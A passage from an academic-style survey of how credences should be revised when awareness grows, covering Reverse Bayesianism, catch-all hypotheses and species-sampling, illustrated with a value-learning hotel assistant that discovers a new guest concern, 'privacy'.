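The coin produces the same pattern, so the model cannot determine which ratio to keep. Classifying the cases doesn't help either. Both stories count as expansion by Steele and Stefánsson's length test, since "another tenant & tenant" is not longer than "Bob & tenant". Mahtani points out that the same change is also a refinement if you start from "landlord" and "tenant", because "tenant" has split in two.

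Steele and Stefánsson do not expect the model to produce a general rule. Since every possibility changes, they see no clear way to separate the credences that a growth in awareness affects from those it doesn't, and they conclude that nothing in the old credences has to stay fixed. This conclusion is consistent with both of Mahtani's stories, but it gives the hotel assistant no guidance.

### Splitting what was already there

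De Canson holds that awareness growth always splits a proposition the agent already had. In her main example, a person has a wrapped book, thinks it may be a novel or a collection of poems, and has never heard of short stories. On her view, a rational person in this position also has a catch-all, "something else". On learning about short stories, the person splits the catch-all into "short stories" and "something else still", leaving "novel" and "poems" unchanged. Every old proposition survives, so there is no problem of matching old propositions with new ones.

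This view also offers a way out of Mahtani's puzzle. With a catch-all, your starting credences in the flat might have been 0.4 for the landlord, 0.4 for Bob and 0.2 for somebody else. For the coin, they might have been 0.5 for heads, 0.3 for tails with a lion and 0.2 for tails with some other picture. In each case, the credence for the new possibility would come out of the 0.2, and your other credences would stay the same. The two stories would no longer start from the same credences, so their different endings would not be surprising.

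But the solution works only if you set some credence aside in advance. De Canson considers someone convinced that the book must be a novel or poems. She treats this as a case of the older problem of logical omniscience. Standard Bayesian theory expects people to recognise every necessary truth and every logical relation between propositions, and real people do not. That may be a fair defence of the theory, which already had this problem, but it does not help the hotel assistant, whose designer built in the same mistake. The assistant's credences in "price" and "comfort" add up to 1, so it has no credence left to split.

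Replying to Steele and Stefánsson in *On Algebra Relativisation*, de Canson (2024) argues that tying the space of possibilities to a person's current awareness leads to "insurmountable difficulties". She proposes tying it instead to the person's "subjective modality", roughly what that person takes to be possible. The assistant's space could then consist of "price" and "comfort" alone. This may describe the assistant accurately before the discovery, but the designer would still have to decide where "privacy" belongs.

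### Two redescriptions of the hotel example

The hotel example has the same form as Mahtani's stories if "comfort" could mean two things. It could mean narrowly that Alice cares most about beds, quiet and space, or broadly that she cares most about something other than price. The two senses coincided, as "Bob" and "tenant" did, while the assistant knew of nothing else a guest might want. They differ once the assistant discovers "privacy", because only the broad sense includes it.

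Suppose "privacy" ends up with a credence of one-sixth. If it is a rival to both old hypotheses, their credences shrink in proportion and stay at a ratio of 3 to 2. If it was part of "comfort" all along, "price" stays at 0.6 and the whole one-sixth comes out of "comfort".

| | Before | "Privacy" is a rival to both | "Privacy" was part of "comfort" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in "price" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
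| Credence in "comfort" (narrow sense) | 0.4 | 0.333 | 0.233 |
| Credence in "privacy" | none | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Expected value of booking X | 18 | 5 | 3 |

The assistant should book X under either redescription, though with much less to gain than before. At a somewhat higher credence in "privacy", the choice depends on the redescription. If "privacy" is a rival, the threshold for dropping the booking is still about 0.23. If it came out of "comfort", its credence p is taken from a hypothesis under which booking is worth +30 and given to one under which it is worth −60. The booking is then worth 18 − 90p, which turns negative when p exceeds 0.20. At a credence of 0.22, the assistant should therefore book only if "privacy" is a rival.

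The choice of redescription also affects bookings where data protection makes no difference. Suppose two other hotels, Y and Z, both protect data. Y is worth 15 more than Z if Alice cares about price, Z is worth 25 more than Y if she cares about comfort, and they are equally good if she cares about privacy. Before the discovery, Z leads by 0.4 × 25 − 0.6 × 15 = 1. If "privacy" is a rival, Z still leads, by about 0.8. If it was part of "comfort", Y leads by about 3.2, so the assistant would switch hotels because of a concern that both hotels satisfy equally.

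"Privacy" may also be compatible with both old hypotheses. Alice could mind what happens to her data whether she cares about price or comfort. If one-sixth of each old hypothesis's credence goes to the version in which she minds, the credences are 0.5 for price alone, 0.1 for price with privacy, 0.333 for comfort alone and 0.067 for comfort with privacy. The versions without privacy have the same credences as in the rival case, and the other two add up to 0.167. But "price" as a whole is still at 0.6, and it would be a mistake to treat Alice as indifferent to cost if she cares about both her budget and her data.

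### Finding out what "comfort" covered

The designer's best evidence is how they set the original credences. Before Alice's recorded choice, "price" and "comfort" had 0.5 each. Suppose those figures came from a survey in which half the guests said they chose mainly on price, and the designer filed everyone else under "comfort". Then guests who care about privacy were already counted under "comfort". Learning about them is no reason to think fewer guests care about price, so the credence for "privacy" should come out of "comfort", as Stonehenge's came out of the lion's.

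Suppose instead that the designer surveyed only guests who had already said they wanted either a low price or a comfortable room. The survey then measured only the relative sizes of those two groups. "Privacy" is a rival, so both old credences should shrink, as they did in the flat. The same applies if the designer had no data and gave each hypothesis 0.5 because there were two on the list.

The designer should also check which guests supplied the probability of 0.4 for Alice's recorded choice under "comfort". If it came from all the guests labeled "comfort", 0.4 was an average. The credences in the last column of the table would then follow if about 19% of those guests were privacy guests, who make that choice with probability 0.9, and the rest made it with a probability of only about 0.29. In that case, "price" can stay at 0.6. But if the 0.4 came only from guests who wanted good beds and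 quiet rooms, it was too low for the whole group, and correcting it would change the 0.6 too.

Running the old assistant on guests who are known to protect their data, to see how it classifies them, can give the wrong answer to this question. Alice's recorded choice was an independent hotel over a chain. Privacy guests nearly always make that choice, and price guests make it more often than comfort guests do, so the old assistant would tend to classify privacy guests under "price". This classification shows which hypothesis their behaviour resembles, but not which group the designer had counted them in when setting the credences.

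The designer can check whether the concerns can occur together by looking at guests who consistently avoid hotels that sell data. If some of them still pick the cheapest remaining hotel and others pay more for a better room, privacy does not replace the old concerns, and each old hypothesis should split.

If the records are missing, the designer can calculate the result under each redescription and check whether the redescriptions lead to different actions. For hotel X, "rival" and "part of comfort" lead to different actions only when the credence in "privacy" is between 0.20 and 0.23. For the choice between Y and Z, they do so as soon as that credence passes 0.04.

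## Revising credence in the old hypotheses

Suppose the hotel assistant has classified "privacy" as a rival to both "price" and "comfort". To give "privacy" any credence, the assistant must take some from the old 0.6 and 0.4. Reverse Bayesianism lets both numbers fall but keeps their ratio at 3 to 2. Two economists derived the rule from assumptions about choice, and several philosophers defend it as the natural extension of conditionalisation. The rule suits rival hypotheses much better than it does other propositions, such as predictions of what Alice will do next.

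### The rule

Steele and Stefánsson state the rule for basic propositions, which contain no "and", "or" or "not". If A and B are basic propositions that cannot both be true, and each had positive credence before awareness grew, then

P(A) / P(B) = P+(A) / P+(B),

where P stands for the old credences and P+ for the new ones. The restriction to basic propositions is needed because the credences of a proposition and its negation always sum to 1, so fixing their ratio would fix both numbers. "Price" would stay at 0.6 and "comfort" at 0.4, which would leave nothing for "privacy".

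### Deriving the rule from choices

Karni and Vierø proposed the rule in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), where they infer a person's credences from her choices. Their *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* (2013) uses the same framework, which consists of the acts a person can choose and the consequences those acts can have. A state lists the consequence of every act.

Suppose the assistant can book hotel X or hotel Y, and either booking could please or annoy Alice. There are four states: both hotels would please her, only X would, only Y would, or neither would. Discovering a new consequence expands this set of states. If the assistant learns that a booking could also leak her data, each hotel has three possible results, which makes nine states, five of them new. Discovering a new act refines the existing states instead. If the assistant finds a third hotel, each of the original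 four states splits in two, according to whether that hotel would please her.

The person also ranks bets on these states. Karni and Vierø's original model uses standard axioms from a 1963 paper by Anscombe and Aumann. Under these axioms, she can compare any two bets, and her preferences never run in a circle. Mixing two bets with the same third bet does not change which she prefers. Improving the prize in a state she considers possible makes a bet better. Some change in the odds can outweigh any prize, however good or bad. These axioms guarantee that exactly one set of credences fits her choices.

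All of this concerns one level of awareness at a time. To connect two levels, Karni and Vierø add an axiom called awareness consistency. It requires that if two bets pay the same as each other in every new state, the person ranks them as she did before the new states occurred to her.

The ratio rule follows from this axiom. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if "comfort" is true, and another gives a two-in-three chance of $100 if "price" is true. The assistant has a 0.4 chance of winning with either ticket, so it is indifferent between them. Neither ticket pays anything if "privacy" is true, so the assistant must remain indifferent after that hypothesis appears. Its new credence in "comfort" must therefore still be two-thirds of its new credence in "price".

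The person does not have to maximise expected utility for this to work. In their second paper, Karni and Vierø assume only that she treats each bet as a lottery with definite probabilities and prefers better chances of better prizes. They again find that, for every old state s,

P(s) = P+(s) / P+(all the old states).

Conditionalising the new credences on the old states thus gives back the old credences, which explains the word "reverse".

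The derivation shows that, to break the rule, the assistant would have to change its mind about two tickets even though the discovery had not affected what either one pays. But anyone who thinks a discovery can give a reason to change the odds will also reject awareness consistency, so the derivation is unlikely to persuade a critic.

### Discoveries that rule out an old state

The original theorem assumes that every state the person considered possible remains possible. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) drops this assumption. In its example, an injured athlete considers taking a painkiller. He is sure that without it he will be ready to compete next year but not next month, and he gives the drug a 0.5 chance of getting him ready next month. Then he discovers that the drug is highly addictive. If he takes it, he will need rehabilitation and may never compete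 again. The discovery adds a state in which the drug ends his career and rules out the state in which it gets him ready next month.

The revised rule preserves credence ratios only among old states that survive. In the athlete's case only one state survives, so there is no ratio to preserve. Karni and colleagues also omit a separate axiom about stable attitudes to known risks, which Dominiak and Tserenjigmid (2018) had shown to be redundant.

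Karni and colleagues defend their revision by arguing that evidence can falsify a hypothesis but can otherwise only support one, so they think it reasonable to delete a falsified state and leave the remaining ratios alone. This is hard to accept as a general account of evidence. Alice's choice of an independent hotel ruled out neither "price" nor "comfort", but it moved their ratio from 1 to 1.5. If ordinary evidence can shift a ratio without eliminating a hypothesis, a discovery might do so too.

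The athlete could also revise in two steps, first adding the new state and later deleting the old one. He might end up with the same credences, but Karni and colleagues point out that the timing matters if he has to decide between the two steps. He may take the drug before he works out that it will keep him from competing next month. They suggest an experiment that measures the odds people would accept immediately after a discovery and again after a delay. The hotel assistant should likewise finish revising before it books anything.

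### What the rule leaves open

Reverse Bayesianism does not determine how much credence the new hypothesis gets. The assistant could move to 0.54 for "price", 0.36 for "comfort" and 0.10 for "privacy", or to 0.06, 0.04 and 0.90. Both preserve the 3 to 2 ratio of "price" to "comfort", but the assistant should book hotel X only under the first.

The rule can leave some credences undetermined even when the probability of the new possibility is known. Suppose the assistant gives 0.6 to the proposition that hotel X would please Alice, then discovers hotel Z and gives it a 0.5 chance of pleasing her. The credence that both would please her could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5. Schipper notes that the economists Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum settle such credences by adding an assumption they call act independence. Roughly, the result of one act gives no information about the result of another,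 so the credence that both hotels would please Alice is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

This still requires a source for the 0.5. Act independence also fits value learning poorly, because the same tastes determine how much Alice likes each hotel. If she cares about privacy and both hotels sell data, she will probably dislike both.

### The argument from conservative change

Philosophers usually defend the rule by comparing it with conditionalisation. Steele and Stefánsson point out that conditionalisation combines two principles. "Certainty" requires an agent to become certain of the proposition it has learned. "Rigidity" requires it to leave its credences conditional on that proposition unchanged. Rigidity makes conditionalisation conservative, since the agent changes its credences no more than it must to accommodate the evidence.

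Richard Bradley, whose *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017) they quote, extends rigidity to awareness growth. Conditional on the old possibilities, the new credence in any old proposition should equal its old credence:

P+(A | the old possibilities) = P(A).

If A and B both lie entirely within the old possibilities, the ratio rule follows, because conditionalising on those possibilities multiplies both credences by the same factor. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) apply similar reasoning to rival scientific theories. They hold that when scientists think of a new theory, their new credences should agree with the old ones on the part of the space that already existed.

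This is persuasive for rival theories, because merely hearing of a third theory is usually no reason to favor one of the first two over the other. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be defensible in such settings but deny that rationality requires it in general.

### Relativity, a surprise party and a film

Their counterexamples all involve a new possibility that is relevant to the relative probability of old propositions. Nineteenth-century physicists had not thought of special relativity, but they could already ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. Once they learned of and accepted Einstein's theory, they grew more confident that it does not. Their acceptance also rested on evidence, so this case does not isolate the effect of awareness. But even a physicist who gave the theory only a little credence would have had some reason to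 change the odds between the two answers.

In a more everyday case, you see your partner entering your best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends or acquaintances. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. Invented numbers show what happens if you give this explanation a credence of 0.5 and assume that people who plan your party together are warm friends.

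| What the two of them are | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Having an affair | 0.80 | 0.400 |
| Warm friends | 0.15 | 0.575 |
| Acquaintances | 0.05 | 0.025 |

An affair was more than five times as likely as warm friendship and is now less likely. "Warm friends" gained credence because it is also true in the new possibility. This shift seems reasonable, but it breaks the ratio rule. It does not break Bradley's rigidity principle, because your credences conditional on there being no party have not changed.

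The same thing can happen in Karni and Vierø's framework. "Hotel X would please Alice" is true in two of the original four states. After the discovery of data leaks, it is true in three of the nine, including one in which X would please her and Y would leak her data. Their theorem fixes the ratios between the old states, but the new states can add more probability to either "X would please her" or "X would annoy her". So the party case is a counterexample to the rule for all basic propositions, but not to the theorem.

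A defender could therefore give up the ratio rule and keep rigidity. Steele and Stefánsson use a refinement to argue against this. They return to the cinema example, and this time you realise that the language of the thriller or comedy could be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose easy language, which you associate with thrillers, so you become more confident that the film is a thriller. For example, your credence in a thriller might start at 0.5. You might then give easy language a credence of 0.8, and a thriller a credence of 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.2 if it is difficult. Your credence in a thriller becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. Rigidity would have kept it at 0.5, since a refinement only splits the old possibilities.

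### Separating awareness from learning

One objection to the film case is that you were reasoning badly at the start. You already knew what the owner was like, so you should have expected an easy film and therefore a thriller. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you had not considered that a film's language could make it easy. You knew most of what the inference required, but you needed the new distinction to complete it.

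Another reply is the two-step account, in which the ratios first stay fixed and then shift. Steele and Stefánsson's objection to the second step applies here, because you receive no message and make no observation between realising that language matters and favouring a thriller.

This answer is convincing for the film, but it does not rule out updating in two steps when a discovery comes with real news. Romanovskiy's examples show how easily discovery and news can be confused. In *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* (Romanovskiy 2022), a quiz contestant called Jill has to say in which century the Treaty of Rapallo was signed. She gives equal credence to each century from the seventeenth to the twentieth. A friend then mentions that the League of Nations was founded in 1920 to promote cooperation. Jill divides the twentieth century at 1920 and decides that the twentieth century is now the most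 likely answer. This breaks the ratio rule, but Jill has also learned a historical fact, so a defender of the rule could reasonably attribute the change to that fact.

Romanovskiy's other quiz question is when Offa of Mercia ruled. Jill sets her credences in proportion to the length of each historical period, with the Middle Ages running from 750 to 1400 and the modern period from 1800 to 2000. That makes the Middle Ages 3.25 times as likely as the modern period. When she hears that historians distinguish early, high and late Middle Ages, she decides that the Middle Ages must have begun earlier than she thought. If she moves the start to 500, the ratio becomes 4.5. Learning of the new distinction has led her to correct a date she used to set her credences.

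Romanovskiy concludes that a failure of the rule can be diagnostic. When keeping a ratio seems wrong, an agent should ask how she set the original credences and whether the discovery has undermined that method. Steele and Stefánsson conclude only that the ratio between the credences in two propositions should stay the same when the discovery is evidentially irrelevant to them. By itself, this is close to saying that ratios should stay the same unless there is a reason to change them. To apply it, an agent needs some way to judge relevance, and Mahtani's cases show that the old credences alone are not enough.

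### Why the arguments for conditionalisation disagree

Pettigrew adapts six arguments for conditionalisation to awareness growth and finds that they support different norms, so they do not settle how to revise credence in the old hypotheses. The arguments form three pairs. In each pair, one argument uses practical payoffs as its measure of success and the other uses the accuracy of credences.

| Argument for conditionalisation | What follows if an old possibility splits | What follows if a new rival appears |
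|---|---|---|
| By the old credences, a plan to conditionalise has the highest expected value | No constraint | No constraint |
| A plan that violates it is sure to do worse than some alternative | The old credences must be an average of the possible new ones | The same |
| By the old credences, the conditionalised credences have the highest expected value | Keep the old credences | No constraint |

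The arguments in the top row fail to constrain awareness growth because the agent cannot calculate the value of a plan for it. She can plan for evidence by listing the possible observations and what she would believe after each, but she cannot do the same for concepts she lacks, because listing one would make her aware of it. Her old possibilities therefore do not determine which discovery she will make.

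The averaging requirement in the middle row is very weak. Suppose you think Jan is equally likely to be on the left or the right. You plan to lower your credence in the left to 5/12 if you come to divide the left into socialists and communists, and to raise it to 7/12 if you come to divide the right into social and fiscal conservatives. Neither change has any obvious justification, but the requirement permits both because they average to 1/2. For any change you make, you can imagine an opposite change that would have balanced it.

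The bottom row gives a definite answer for refinements, but Pettigrew thinks it is too strict. Suppose you know nothing about Jan, so you give "liberal", "centrist" and "conservative" 1/3 each. You then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. Pettigrew considers it reasonable to give each of the four positions 1/4, as you would have if you had known about them from the start. That raises your credence in "liberal" from 1/3 to 1/2.

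A machine should be cautious about following this example. Suppose the hotel assistant's designer divided "comfort" into "good beds" and "quiet rooms" and gave all three hypotheses equal starting credences. If Alice's recorded choice had a probability of 0.4 under each of the two comfort hypotheses, the ratio of "price" to "comfort" would fall from 1.5 to 0.75. A designer could make the assistant favour any hypothesis by listing more versions of it. Equal division may be permissible for someone with no other information, but it makes the result depend heavily on how the hypotheses are listed.

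Pettigrew's own explanation is that the arguments assume the old credences still have authority. An agent has reason to follow them while they express her view of the world, but a discovery may make her step back from that view. This typically happens when she realises she would have started with different credences if she had known of the new possibility. Usually only some of her credences lose their authority. Learning that Jan might be a leftist may unsettle the agent's opinions about Jan's politics, but not about how many white rhinos are left.

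One objection is that changing credences without evidence guarantees avoidable inaccuracy. Suppose you give rain tomorrow a credence of 0.4 and later, having learned nothing, change it to 0.6. If you score each credence by its squared distance from the truth, your total error is 0.52 whether or not it rains. A credence of 0.5 both times would have given a total error of 0.50. Pettigrew replies that by the time you reconsider, you can no longer choose your earlier credence. Keeping 0.4 would be more accurate than switching to 0.6 if it stays dry and less accurate if it rains, so neither choice is guaranteed to be better.

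Pettigrew holds that no norm determines when old credences should lose their authority. That may describe people well, but someone designing a value learner needs a rule. The most usable part of the account is the counterfactual question of which starting credences the designer would have chosen if the new hypothesis had been on the list.

### Discoveries that carry information

Sometimes a discovery comes with evidence that the agent could not have understood before. In *Unforeseen Evidence*, a patient gives disease A a credence of 1/2 and diseases B and C 1/4 each. The doctor says that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that tests have ruled out C2. The patient has no old credence in C2, so he cannot simply conditionalise.

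Under a rule called extended Bayesianism, he first extends his old credences to the new distinction and then conditionalises. If he splits his credence in C equally between C1 and C2, he has 1/2 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/8 for each variant. Ruling out C2 leaves 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. A different split changes the final numbers, but A remains twice as likely as B. The news contradicts no part of A or B, so it can lower C relative to them but cannot change the ratio between them.

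This two-step account avoids Steele and Stefánsson's objection, because the doctor's news prompts the second step. But it places almost no limits on how credences can change when the evidence cuts across all the old possibilities. The doctor could instead have described a new blood marker and said that the patient has it. That marker might be common in A and rare in B, or the reverse, so the patient could reach almost any new credences, as long as he left impossible diseases at zero.

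A discovery can also be informative because it shows the agent that she had missed something. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) models an agent who suspects that she is unaware of some propositions. She represents them with "shadow propositions", placeholders whose meaning she does not know. When she becomes aware of a real proposition, she discards every possibility that had no placeholder for it and rescales the probabilities of the rest. She then decides which placeholder the new proposition replaces.

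Becoming aware of something new can change an agent's other beliefs. In one example, an agent sees someone behaving strangely. He thinks he is probably aware of everything relevant, so he concludes that the other person is irrational. When he discovers a fact he had missed, he realises that the other person may have had a good reason.

An overseer watching Alice could reason the same way. Suppose the overseer has credence 0.8 that the assistant's list of concerns is complete. The overseer's credence that Alice's odd bookings are careless is 0.9 if the list is complete and 0.3 if it is not, which gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Discovering any missing concern shows that the list is incomplete, so the credence in carelessness drops to 0.3, even before the overseer has worked out whether Alice has that concern.

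Halpern and Piermont present this as a reason to reject the ratio rule for agents who think about their own unawareness. The agent still updates by ordinary conditionalisation, on the fact that something was missing. But the model constrains the new beliefs only if the agent had already given that fact some credence, which the hotel assistant had not.

### Doubt about the old credences

Even an agent who applies the ratio rule to every set of credences she considers can appear to break it. Schipper describes an agent who is unsure which credences to adopt and picks the set she considers most probable. She gives most of her probability to a set in which p and not-p have credence 1/2 each, and a small probability to one in which p has 2/3 and not-p has 1/3.

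Suppose her confidence in the even credences is 0.9. She then becomes aware of another proposition, q, which splits both p and not-p. The ratio rule does not determine how to divide them, so there are many ways to extend the even credences. Schipper lets her spread her 0.9 equally over ten of these, giving each 0.09. She considers only one way to extend the alternative, which keeps its 0.1. The extended alternative is now the most probable set of credences, so she adopts it, and p becomes twice as likely as not-p. If she were more confident at the start, she would need more extensions to produce the same result, but Schipper shows that it can happen however small her initial doubt is.

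The example needs a small correction. For the extended alternative, Schipper gives credences of 2/4, 1/4, 1/16 and 3/16, where the first two belong to p. These make p three times as likely as not-p, so they do not extend credences of 2/3 and 1/3. The argument works with the figures 3/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6 from an earlier illustration in the same paper, which preserve the ratio of 2 to 1.

The result depends on the agent using only the most probable set of credences. If she averaged over all the sets, her credence in p would be 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.517, both before and after the discovery. The even credences stop being the most probable only because their support is divided among several sets. So the example is more a reason for caution about systems that keep several models but act only on the most probable one than a reason to abandon the ratio rule. Schipper also doubts the rule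 for a different reason. If an agent learns that the possibilities behind her credences were incomplete, it is unclear why she should still trust the ratios between those credences, especially after an experience or idea that transforms her outlook.

### How people revise

Experiments suggest that people often keep their old ratios. An early version of the main study, *Reverse Bayesianism*, reports two pre-registered experiments in which participants encountered an unforeseen event. They did not systematically depart from the rule, and they did not seem to expect an unknown event when they had no reasonable way to foresee one.

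According to Becker and colleagues, the rule held when the changed world still contained elements of the old one. The published version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), contrasts this with cases where a change of regime was possible. In those cases, people eventually abandoned their model of the old world for a completely different one.

The results help predict what an overseer will do. An overseer who hears about "privacy" will probably keep comparing "price" and "comfort" as before, unless something suggests that the whole account of Alice was wrong. The results don't show how people ought to revise, however. The absence of a systematic departure also doesn't mean that each participant followed the rule, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

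### Which ratios to keep

In the hotel example, the same discovery leaves one ratio unchanged and changes another. Suppose "privacy" is a rival hypothesis and gets a credence of one-sixth, and Alice will soon choose again between an independent hotel and a chain. As with her recorded choice, the probability that she chooses the independent is 0.6 under "price", 0.4 under "comfort" and 0.9 under "privacy".

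| Proposition | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cares about price | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Alice cares about comfort | 0.4 | 0.333 |
| She picks an independent hotel next time | 0.52 | 0.583 |
| She picks a chain next time | 0.48 | 0.417 |

The ratio of "price" to "comfort" stays at 1.5, but the ratio of "independent" to "chain" rises from about 1.08 to 1.4. Keeping both ratios fixed would be a mistake because, if the assistant's predictions under each hypothesis stay the same, the odds of "independent" to "chain" can remain at 0.52 to 0.48 only if "privacy" has a credence of zero.

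If the new hypothesis N has credence p and excludes all the old ones, and the assistant keeps both the ratios between the old hypotheses and their predictions, its new credence in any old proposition E is

P+(E) = (1 − p) × P(E) + p × P+(E | N).

Adding a new hypothesis N leaves the ratio between the probabilities of two propositions unchanged if N rules out both, as "privacy" rules out "price" and "comfort", or if their ratio under N is the same as it was before. "Privacy" favours an independent hotel by 9 to 1, so the odds on an independent hotel have to change. The assistant should therefore apply the ratio rule to its reward hypotheses and recalculate its predictions from them.

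How much the ratio of "price" to "comfort" matters depends on the decision. With "privacy" at one-sixth, booking hotel X remains worthwhile unless "price" is more than nine times as likely as "comfort", so a moderate error in the ratio would do no harm. The choice between hotels Y and Z is much more sensitive to the ratio. Y is worth 15 more than Z under "price", and Z is worth 25 more than Y under "comfort", so Y becomes the better choice once the ratio passes about 1.67.

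Even for rival hypotheses, the assistant should keep the old ratio only if the reasons for it still hold. Suppose the designer, while looking into data policies, finds that chains give large discounts to guests who share their data. A guest who cares about price would have been less likely to choose the independent hotel, perhaps with a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.6. Starting again from equal credences, Alice's recorded choice now favours "comfort" by 4 to 3. The assistant should use that ratio in place of the old one, whatever credence it gives to "privacy".

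## Giving the new hypothesis a credence

Reverse Bayesianism doesn't settle the credence in "privacy", so the hotel assistant has to set it some other way. It first needs the credence it would have given "privacy" before Alice's recorded choice. This can come from credence held in reserve for unlisted hypotheses, or from a record of how often such hypotheses have turned up before. The assistant then has to work out how far Alice's choice raises that credence, although nobody had the hypothesis in mind when she made it.

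### A reserve for "something else"

A designer who expects to have missed some hypotheses can include a catch-all for them from the start, as the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970. John Earman later compared the catch-all to a well from which new theories draw their first probability, leaving the probabilities of older theories unchanged. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) turns the idea into a method for revising credences.

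Their example is a food inspector who tests five restaurant dishes for salmonella. She assumes each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and 20% if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive. The probability of this is one in ten billion if the kitchen is careful and about one in three thousand if it is careless. If she began with equal credences, she should now think a careless kitchen more than three million times as likely as a careful one.

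But five positives were improbable even for a careless kitchen, and it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive. She takes this hypothesis out of the catch-all, gives it a prior as if she had thought of it at the start, and compares how probable each hypothesis made the results. With equal priors, contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as likely as a careless kitchen. Even if contaminated strips had started at one in a thousand, with the rest split evenly between the two kinds of kitchen, they would now be about six times as likely as a careless kitchen.

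The hotel assistant has much weaker evidence. Suppose its designer had reserved 0.1 for "something else" and given "price" and "comfort" 0.45 each. To update the reserve after seeing Alice's recorded choice, the assistant would need to know how probable that choice was if she cared about something else. If the probability was 0, the reserve would fall to 0, and if it was 1, the reserve would rise to 0.18. In either case, "price" would end up 1.5 times as likely as "comfort".

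Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore don't put a number on the catch-all's prior or on its likelihood (the probability it gives to the evidence). In the "vocal" version of their method, the agent writes symbols for both. In the "silent" version, she makes all her credences conditional on the truth being among the hypotheses she has listed. They recommend staying silent during ordinary learning and turning vocal when a new hypothesis appears, just long enough to give it a prior and rescore the evidence. They accept that this yields only conditional beliefs, which is a problem for an assistant that has to act, because an unlisted concern could still spoil the booking.

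Earman worried that the credence reserved for new hypotheses would run out. If each new hypothesis takes half of what remains of a reserve of 0.1, the first starts at 0.05 and the fifth at about 0.003, however plausible they are. Wenmackers and Romeijn answer that the problem arises only if the reserve has a definite size, but an agent that needs a number for its decisions cannot use this answer.

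### Whether any number could be justified

Many philosophers think no definite credence in a catch-all could be justified. Wesley Salmon wrote of its "utter intractability". As de Canson reconstructs their reasoning, nobody knows what "something else" amounts to, so nobody can tell how well it fits the evidence.

She replies that people can know a lot about a proposition without knowing its content. If the friend who gave you a wrapped book loves experimental literature, you have reason to think that it is neither a novel nor a collection of poems. A physicist who knows how many theories her predecessors abandoned may be confident that the current ones are wrong too. Listed hypotheses can also be as obscure as a catch-all. If the two candidates listed in fundamental physics are supersymmetry and quantum gravity, someone with no training understands them no better than "something else".

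These replies show that a catch-all can sometimes have a reasoned credence, but they don't supply one for the hotel assistant. In de Canson's cases, the reason comes from knowledge of the person who chose the book or from the track record of earlier theories. A designer would need something similar. Romanovskiy still argues against giving a catch-all any definite prior or likelihood, and prefers Wenmackers and Romeijn's version. But Romanovskiy also finds no good argument that an agent must always include a catch-all.

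### Agents who expect surprises

Economists have worked out how a reserve would show up in someone's choices. In *Awareness of unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2017) add a consequence called "none of the above" to their earlier framework. In their example, a patient can take an old drug or a new one, and each may succeed, fail or have an unforeseen side effect. The patient has a credence in every state and gives the unknown consequence a utility, which is low if the unknown frightens her and high if it excites her.

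Suppose success has utility 10 and failure 0. The old drug succeeds with probability 0.7 and never has unforeseen consequences, so its expected utility is 7. The new drug succeeds with probability 0.75, fails with probability 0.15 and has an unforeseen consequence with probability 0.1. If that consequence has utility u, the new drug's expected utility is 7.5 + 0.1u, and the patient prefers the old drug if u is below −5. She might then bet that the new drug is more likely to succeed and still take the old one. Karni and Vierø point out that this pattern reveals awareness of unawareness, because someone who considered only success and failure would take the drug she would bet on.

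When the patient discovers a new consequence, their rule preserves the ratios among her credences in the states she could already describe fully. It also preserves the ratios among her credences in the states she couldn't, counting each together with the finer states it splits into. But her total credence in further surprises can stay the same, fall, as when explorers mapped a new region and had less left to discover, or rise, as when the discovery of DNA's structure opened up new questions.

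This suggests a better answer to Earman's worry. Suppose the assistant has credences of 0.54 in "price", 0.36 in "comfort" and 0.1 in "something else", and that finding "privacy" leaves its designer just as suspicious that other concerns are missing. The reserve for "something else" can stay at 0.1 if "privacy" takes its credence from the old hypotheses. If "privacy" gets 0.1, "price" would fall to 0.48 and "comfort" to 0.32, leaving the reserve just as large for the next discovery.

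Karni and Vierø's model shows how to infer a reserve from an agent's choices, but an agent can satisfy the model's axioms whether its reserve is 0.01 or 0.5. The designer still needs evidence about how often surprises happen.

### Counting past surprises

Suppose a hotel company knows the main concern of each of nine earlier guests and wants to know how likely the tenth is to have a concern that none of them had. Statisticians call this the species-sampling problem, because a naturalist collecting animals similarly wants to know how likely the next specimen is to belong to a new species.

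One solution imagines an urn that starts with a single black ball of weight θ. The chance of drawing a ball is proportional to its weight. Drawing the black ball means that something new has turned up, so you put it back with a ball of a new colour. Drawing a coloured ball means that a known kind has come up again, so you put it back with another of the same colour. Each added ball has weight 1. After n draws, the coloured balls therefore weigh n in total and the black ball still weighs θ, so

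P(the next item is new) = θ / (θ + n).

A kind that has come up m times has probability m / (θ + n). The mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed the version with θ = 1 in 1838. In that version, the chance that the tenth guest has a new concern is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1.

This is the chance of any unlisted concern, so it gives the size of the whole reserve and an upper limit for "privacy" alone. The record can also help us choose θ. Nine guests should have about 2.8 different concerns between them on average with θ = 1, and about 5.5 with θ = 5. If the nine guests cared only about price or comfort, the lower value fits better.

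But the formula doesn't depend on how many surprises there have been. It gives 0.1 whether the nine guests had one concern between them or nine. A version with a second parameter, α, corrects this. If k different kinds have turned up so far, the chance of a new one is (θ + αk)/(θ + n). With θ = 1 and α = 0.5, two concerns among nine guests give 0.2, and nine concerns give 0.55.

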